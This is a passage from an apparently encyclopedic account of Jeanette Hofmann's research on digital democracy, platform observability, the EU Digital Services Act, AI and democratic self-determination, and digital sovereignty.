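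The commission produced about 2,000 pages and 400 recommendations, according to *Deutsche Netzpolitik*, an assessment by FIfF, an association of computer professionals. Hofmann joined the opposition parties and several other experts in proposing additional recommendations on democracy and the state, published in *Ergänzende Handlungsempfehlungen* (Beckedahl, Freude and colleagues, 2012).

The most visible result was a permanent Bundestag committee on digital policy, which the commission had recommended. Haunss and Hofmann thought the committee had only a minor role, since it met in private and could only advise. They saw more promise in the government's "Digital Agenda" of 2014, which for the first time combined the ministries' internet plans in one programme. Hofmann believed the commission's main achievement was to act as a "network node" that gave scattered public debates about the internet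 a focus and kept them going. This is plausible, although she was judging work she had taken part in.

### Civic engagement and the Weizenbaum groups

HIIG housed the project office for the third federal report on civic engagement. Hofmann chaired the report's commission and Theresa Züger directed the office. The federal government published the report in May 2020 as *Dritter Engagementbericht*. It drew on interviews with 1,006 people aged 14 to 27 about their voluntary work. According to the English summary by Hofmann, Züger and colleagues, *Third Civic Engagement Report*, nearly two thirds had volunteered in the previous year, and 43.2% of those volunteers did at least part of their work through digital media. Only 2.7% worked entirely that way. Clubs and associations remained the most common setting, so the commission concluded that digital engagement was adding to older forms rather than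 replacing them.

Going online had not made engagement more equal, however. In *Engagiert in der digitalen Welt* ("Engaged in the Digital World"), Hofmann stressed that whether young people took part still depended on their backgrounds, and that digital engagement was largely confined to the well educated.

Meanwhile Hofmann had joined the new Weizenbaum Institute as a principal investigator. Until September 2022 she was responsible for two groups, one on democracy and digitalisation and the other on "quantification and social regulation", or how measuring people and their behaviour becomes a way of steering them. She now leads the group that replaced them, "Technology, Power and Domination", with Lena Ulbricht and Clara Iglesias Keller.

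In German social theory, domination (*Herrschaft*) means power that has settled into a lasting order. The group asks what forms of domination digital infrastructures contain, how the power of states relates to that of companies, and how democratic institutions can keep both in check. *Technology, Power, and Domination*, the Weizenbaum Institute's description of the group's programme, lists two main subjects. The first is how platforms organise markets, communication and social relations, and the second is AI, which the researchers treat as an automated way of producing knowledge and making decisions, for example in public administration. They also compare how different countries regulate and support these technologies, and study how civic groups develop alternatives to them.

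## Democracy, platforms and artificial intelligence

### Technology and political action

Since about 2017, Hofmann has written mainly about how digital technology and democracy shape each other. In *Mediated democracy*, Hofmann (2019) rejected the assumption that technology is an outside force to which politics merely reacts. Many people in the 1990s shared this assumption when they expected the internet to renew democracy, as did many who later blamed social media for the decay of public debate. She pointed out that researchers rarely ask how changes in democracy have shaped the media.

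Hofmann uses "mediated democracy" to name a way of studying democracy, not a particular type of democracy. Citizens of a large country never all meet, so they need some medium to form opinions and act together. Democracy and its media therefore develop together, and each makes certain forms of the other possible.

Hofmann took this idea from Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities* (1983), a book on the origins of nationalism. Anderson described how newspaper readers came to see themselves as a nation because each knew that thousands of strangers were reading the same paper every morning. This required both the printing press and a market for publishers, which depended on rising literacy, a taste for non-religious reading and languages shared across large regions. National politics, in turn, influenced what newspapers became. Hofmann calls such a combination a "constellation", a set of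 conditions that makes some political actions possible without determining which ones people take.

Computer networks could have developed differently. In the 1990s many experts expected the telephone administrations' centrally run data networks to replace the internet. The planners of services such as France's Minitel expected people to use them to read official information and shopping offers. The internet prevailed while governments were privatising telephone networks and the public was losing faith in planning and hierarchy. Its supporters described its design in the political language of the time, as a liberation from central control. Hofmann wrote that this view largely ignored the institutions that limit power and enforce the law, a criticism that also applies to some of her own early hopes for the internet.

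She then used the same approach to explain social media. Party loyalty and voter turnout had been falling in Europe long before social networks existed. Citizens were turning to single issues and increasingly watched and criticised their representatives instead of trusting them. These habits influenced how people used the networks and what the networks became, and the networks then changed what people expected to achieve through politics. Hofmann called the networks a "training ground" for new forms of political action.

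One of her examples is the climate movement Fridays for Future, which spread quickly across borders with little formal organisation. Sharing a post about a protest takes almost no effort, but it shows other people that the cause has support. Very occasionally, enough of these small acts add up to a mass movement. Parties have borrowed from such movements, for instance by letting supporters who are not members take part in leadership elections. But the platforms also turn political conversation into data and earn money from it, and a movement that organises on them depends on infrastructure that global companies control.

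The timing is good evidence that social media did not start the decline of parties. It says less about whether they made the decline faster or worse. Hofmann's account allows for this, since she accepts that technology affects politics too, but it offers no way to estimate how much. A government deciding whether to restrict a recommendation system would need at least a rough estimate. (Hofmann described the article as offering "building blocks" rather than a finished model.)

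### What "digital democracy" means

Hofmann developed the argument further in *Digital democracy* (Berg and Hofmann, 2021), written with Sebastian Berg, a colleague at the WZB. The paper defines its subject as the relationship between collective self-government and the digital infrastructures through which people practise it. The concept has an analytical side, which concerns how digital technologies influence political engagement and government, and a normative side, which concerns democratic principles such as freedom and equality. These principles can conflict, and people keep reinterpreting them, so democracy is always unfinished and citizens can change it.

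People have repeatedly hoped that a new technology would make democracy more direct by removing the intermediaries between citizens and political decisions. In the 1980s, reformers wanted to hold electronic town hall meetings over two-way cable television. Internet pioneers in the 1990s imagined self-governing communities beyond the reach of the state. In the 2000s, blogs and other services that let anyone publish raised hopes of mass participation within representative democracy.

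Berg and Hofmann argue that digital technology changes these intermediaries instead of removing them, and call the process "re-intermediation". For example, if a party moves its decisions from local meetings to an online platform, members may no longer need a branch chairman to pass on their views. But whoever designs the platform now influences which proposals members see and how they can vote on them.

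Other scholars put more of the blame for democracy's troubles on technology. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati writes of "disintermediation", the loss of the parties and media that used to stand between citizens and power. Shoshana Zuboff, known for the term "surveillance capitalism", argues that the companies that collect people's data hold a new kind of power. Berg and Hofmann do not deny either development, but they argue that such accounts give technology and its business models too large a role, and that accounts of experiment and reform better show what citizens could do next.

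Their best evidence is that similar technology can serve very different politics. Barcelona has used digital platforms to involve residents in running the city. Under what some writers call "data democracy", a government instead analyses data about its population to find out what people need, which can replace public participation. Both models rely on software and data, so the technology alone cannot explain the difference.

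In the article, Berg and Hofmann also say more about power than Hofmann did in her 2019 paper. Governments want platforms' data for policing and intelligence, and they rely on platforms to enforce the law by removing illegal content. Berg and Hofmann see a risk that the interests of governments and platforms will align at the expense of public oversight and users' rights. They look for counterweights in campaigns for an internet bill of rights, protests by technology workers, and software that civic groups build for themselves.

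A weakness of the definition is its breadth. Almost every democratic institution now uses digital infrastructure, so "digital democracy" could soon mean the same as "democracy". Hofmann and her co-authors narrowed the term "governance" in 2017 to avoid a similar problem. The breadth of "digital democracy" is partly deliberate, because Berg and Hofmann hold that self-government has always depended on some medium. The concept helps in asking how that dependence changes, but it can hardly distinguish digital democracies from others.

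### Why transparency is not enough

Anyone who wants to know how platforms affect democracy needs information that the platforms' owners hold. Lawmakers usually respond by demanding transparency. Germany's State Media Treaty, for example, requires platforms to disclose the criteria by which they rank and recommend content. Rieder and Hofmann (2020), in *Towards platform observability*, argued that such disclosures reveal much less than lawmakers expect. (Bernhard Rieder is a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam.)

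One reason is that people have to interpret information and choose what to disclose and in what form. Organisations also adapt when they know that others are watching. They may produce orderly reports for inspectors while the real work continues informally. Some businesses and politicians even support transparency rules to avoid stricter regulation.

The other reason is technical. Many of the systems that platforms use learn their own rules from data, so they do not fit the picture people often have of an algorithm as a "black box" that an inspector could open. A spam filter is a simple example. Users mark some emails as spam, and the filter learns how strongly each word is associated with spam. Every word in a new email then contributes a little to the result, so there is usually no single reason why the filter blocked it. YouTube's recommendation system is far more complicated. One model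 picks hundreds of candidates from all the videos on the site, and a second ranks them, using signals from billions of users.

An inspector with YouTube's source code would therefore still not know which videos the site recommends to whom. The recommendations also change as people watch new videos and engineers adjust the software, so an audit can be out of date soon after it ends. Rieder and Hofmann distinguish a platform's conduct, meaning the rules and designs its owner chooses, from its behaviour, which also includes what users do and how the owner responds. Even the company does not fully control this behaviour or know everything that is happening.

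### What observability requires

Rieder and Hofmann proposed "observability" as a more practical goal, meaning that outsiders can continuously study how a platform behaves instead of depending on its owner's occasional disclosures. They intended it as part of regulation, not a substitute for it.

It requires researchers to look beyond unfair algorithms to platforms' effects on housing, work, culture and elections, and to judge those effects by the public interest. What counts as the public interest is a matter for continuing debate. The evidence might lead a society to ban a practice altogether, such as targeting political messages at narrow groups of voters.

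Observation must also be continuous. In Germany, for example, petrol stations have to report their current prices to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, which makes them available to websites and apps in real time. Most access to platform data in 2020 was far less dependable. Facebook had agreed to share data with selected academics, but delays and restrictions held up the work, and the company could end such schemes at any time. When researchers at New York University used a browser plugin to study how advertisers targeted people on Facebook, the company sent them a cease-and-desist letter. In 2017 the city of Amsterdam began collecting data from Airbnb's website without waiting for the company's cooperation. It wanted to study the effects on housing and check whether landlords were obeying the rules on short-term rentals.

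Finally, Rieder and Hofmann wanted researchers, journalists, civic groups and regulators to help make sense of the data by contributing different kinds of knowledge, from interviews and fieldwork as well as statistics. They considered many existing projects short-lived and somewhat amateurish, so they suggested a permanent European Platform Observatory with public funding and support from regulators.

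With this kind of access, a regulator could investigate whether YouTube draws its users into an ever narrower range of videos. This was hard to establish in 2020 because YouTube's official data interface listed related videos but not personalised recommendations, which mattered most. France's broadcasting regulator had to study the system through the accounts of 39 employees and four invented users. Under an observability regime, it could compare what many kinds of users see and repeat the comparison whenever YouTube changes its software. If recommendations narrowed immediately after a change, the regulator would have some evidence of cause and effect, which the idea of a constellation does not provide by itself.

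### Privacy and European law

Continuously observing platforms also means observing the people who use them. *Outside the Black Box*, an article in the Weizenbaum Institute's journal, supports much of the observability programme but raises this difficulty. Observability requires access to content but provides no clear way to separate public from private discussion. For instance, a post in a group with thousands of members could reasonably count as either.

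Rieder and Hofmann had anticipated part of the problem and suggested anonymising data, publishing only aggregate figures or limiting access to certain groups. They also suggested that researchers could run their analyses on a platform's own servers, so that the data never left. They accepted that privacy might sometimes call for more restrictions on access. These measures can protect individuals, but they do not settle which conversations outsiders should be allowed to study.

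The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 puts part of the idea into law. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. Their project must concern "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, or the measures companies take against them. The detailed procedure has applied since 29 October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can request publicly accessible data directly from the platform.

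*Outside the Black Box* treats the act as a mixture of conventional rules on explaining algorithms and newer observability rules. The right to non-public data meets one of Rieder and Hofmann's main demands, because companies no longer have the final say over who may study them. But the right is narrower than their proposal, since it leaves out smaller platforms and covers public-interest projects only if they also concern a systemic risk. The act also does not create the kind of observatory they wanted.

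### Artificial intelligence as something people can shape

Hofmann turned to AI and democracy in a 2022 essay, "Demokratie und Künstliche Intelligenz", and in a lecture at the University of Hamburg that November, *Imagining Democracy through the Lens of Learning Machines* (Hofmann 2022). She and Clara Iglesias Keller, who co-lead the Weizenbaum group on technology and power, later wrote a chapter on the subject.

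In *Machine Learning, Political Participation and the Transformations of Democratic Self-Determination*, Hofmann and Iglesias Keller (2024) think that the common view of machine learning as a threat to democracy underestimates how far people can still shape the technology. They consider it important that machine learning could violate fundamental rights or replace democratic decisions, but note that democracies constantly renegotiate rights and institutions and that the technology is far from mature. The chapter develops this point through three areas of criticism: bias in algorithms, automated decision-making, and AI's influence on how societies produce knowledge.

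Bias is an example of how the argument can work in practice. If critics find that a public agency's software treats one group worse than another, people have to discuss what equal treatment would mean and whether the agency should use the software at all. That discussion is a form of democratic participation, but it can change the technology only if somebody has the power and the will to act on it. The argument from immaturity will also weaken over time, because AI systems become harder to replace as more offices and companies build their work around them.

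### Disinformation as political action

Hofmann has also resisted technological explanations of disinformation. At the 2024 re:publica conference, she gave a talk on disinformation in times of democratic regression. She proposed treating disinformation as political action and as a symptom of democratic decline. People mostly discuss it as a problem of social networks and AI, which portrays everyone as a potential victim of algorithmic manipulation.

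This changes what a remedy has to achieve. If a politician falsely claims that an election was stolen, a platform can remove the posts or label a fake image, but the politician still has a motive for lying, and supporters who distrust the electoral authorities may still want to believe the claim. A ranking system that favours outrage could also spread the lie to many more people. Treating disinformation as political action is therefore a good argument against relying on technical fixes alone, but a weak one against regulating platforms.

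At the same conference, Hofmann discussed responsible AI with Pandu Nayak, Google's chief scientist for search. The re:publica programme announced a critical discussion of generative AI and its effects on web search and the reliability of information. Hofmann also joined a panel on the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital policy that governments were then negotiating. One of the panel's questions was who needed to be involved, a question that had occupied her at ICANN and the UN summit two decades earlier.

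### The acatech paper of 2026

In April 2026 Hofmann and eight other scholars published *Mensch und Gesellschaft in der digitalen Transformation* ("People and Society in the Digital Transformation"), a paper on digital policy, with acatech, the academy she had joined the previous autumn. In it, Neuberger, Bimmer and colleagues criticise the common slogan that society must become "fit" for digitalisation. They argue that this presents technological change as something people can only adapt to, and leaves out the question of whether the most powerful platform and AI companies should set its direction. They want the public to decide what the technology is for, and call for careful monitoring of its real effects, especially unintended ones.

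On AI, Neuberger and colleagues want safeguards for personal data and against discrimination. They argue that people must not lose control over how AI systems reach decisions, and that the companies providing these systems must not gain one-sided, unchecked power. But they also warn against letting these concerns hold back useful innovation, such as in medical diagnosis. They write that AI agents and applications of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-like abilities, could bring developments that are still almost impossible to assess.

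The paper distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without human intervention. For citizens, autonomy means living under rules they helped make. An automated credit check can reduce a citizen's autonomy, because it may seriously affect people who can neither understand nor influence the result. Neuberger and colleagues therefore want humans to set the goals of autonomous systems and to be able to check that the systems keep to them.

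They also suggest that whether a verdict is fair, transparent and open to challenge may one day matter more than whether the judge reached it alone or followed an AI system's recommendation. That standard would be hard to meet because, as Rieder and Hofmann explained in the case of platforms, a learning system's output often cannot be traced to particular reasons. A defendant who does not know the reasons for a recommendation will struggle to contest it.

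The biggest change from Hofmann's earlier work concerns digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to control the technology it depends on. In 2021 Berg and Hofmann wrote that appeals to sovereignty mainly justified a stronger nation state and did little for democracy. In the 2026 paper, Neuberger and colleagues call on Germany and Europe to strengthen their digital sovereignty. They give political reasons. European platforms and public debate depend heavily on American software and cloud services, while democratic institutions in the United States are eroding. Owners such as Elon Musk use their platforms for political influence, and dominant technology companies often refuse to follow EU digital law.

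The two positions are partly compatible. The nine authors want citizens to help shape digital policy, and they would base international partnerships on shared democratic values more than on geography, naming Canada as a more reliable partner than Hungary under Viktor Orbán. But the older objection still applies to any programme that reduces dependence on American companies without giving citizens more say over what replaces them. Because Hofmann wrote the paper with others, it is unclear how far the change reflects her own thinking.
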